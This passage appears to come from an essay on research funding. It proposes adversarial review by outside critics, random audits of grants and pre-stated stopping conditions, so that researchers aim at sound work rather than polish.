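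A funder can address this directly through adversarial review, paying a capable critic to find the most serious faults in the work and letting the researcher reply. This would probably do the most harm at the start, when an idea has many obvious faults and reviewers already give risks too much weight, so it makes more sense after several years. The critic should come from outside the researcher's circle, since people with the same training may miss the same faults. To save money, the funder could have a random half of its grants thoroughly critiqued, without saying in advance which. In the earlier illustration of You and colleagues' model, this was enough to make authors put all their effort into sound work. Real researchers may respond differently, but even a moderate chance of a serious critique should discourage polish that doesn't make the work sounder.

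Researchers could also say at the start what would make them abandon a project. For example, someone who believes that very different minds form the same concepts might agree to stop if several kinds of neural network turned out to represent the world in unrelated ways. This makes it harder to reinterpret every failure as a partial success. Funders also learn something when a researcher can't think of anything that would change their mind.

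Researchers may choose questions for which stopping conditions are easy to write, which would bring back the streetlight effect. Funders can reduce this risk by accepting conditions that people have to judge. For example, a researcher might agree to stop if, after four years, two critics named at the start still think the project's central distinction is confused and can explain why. This test is much less exact than a benchmark score, and the critics could be wrong, so the funder should hear the researcher's reply before ending the grant.
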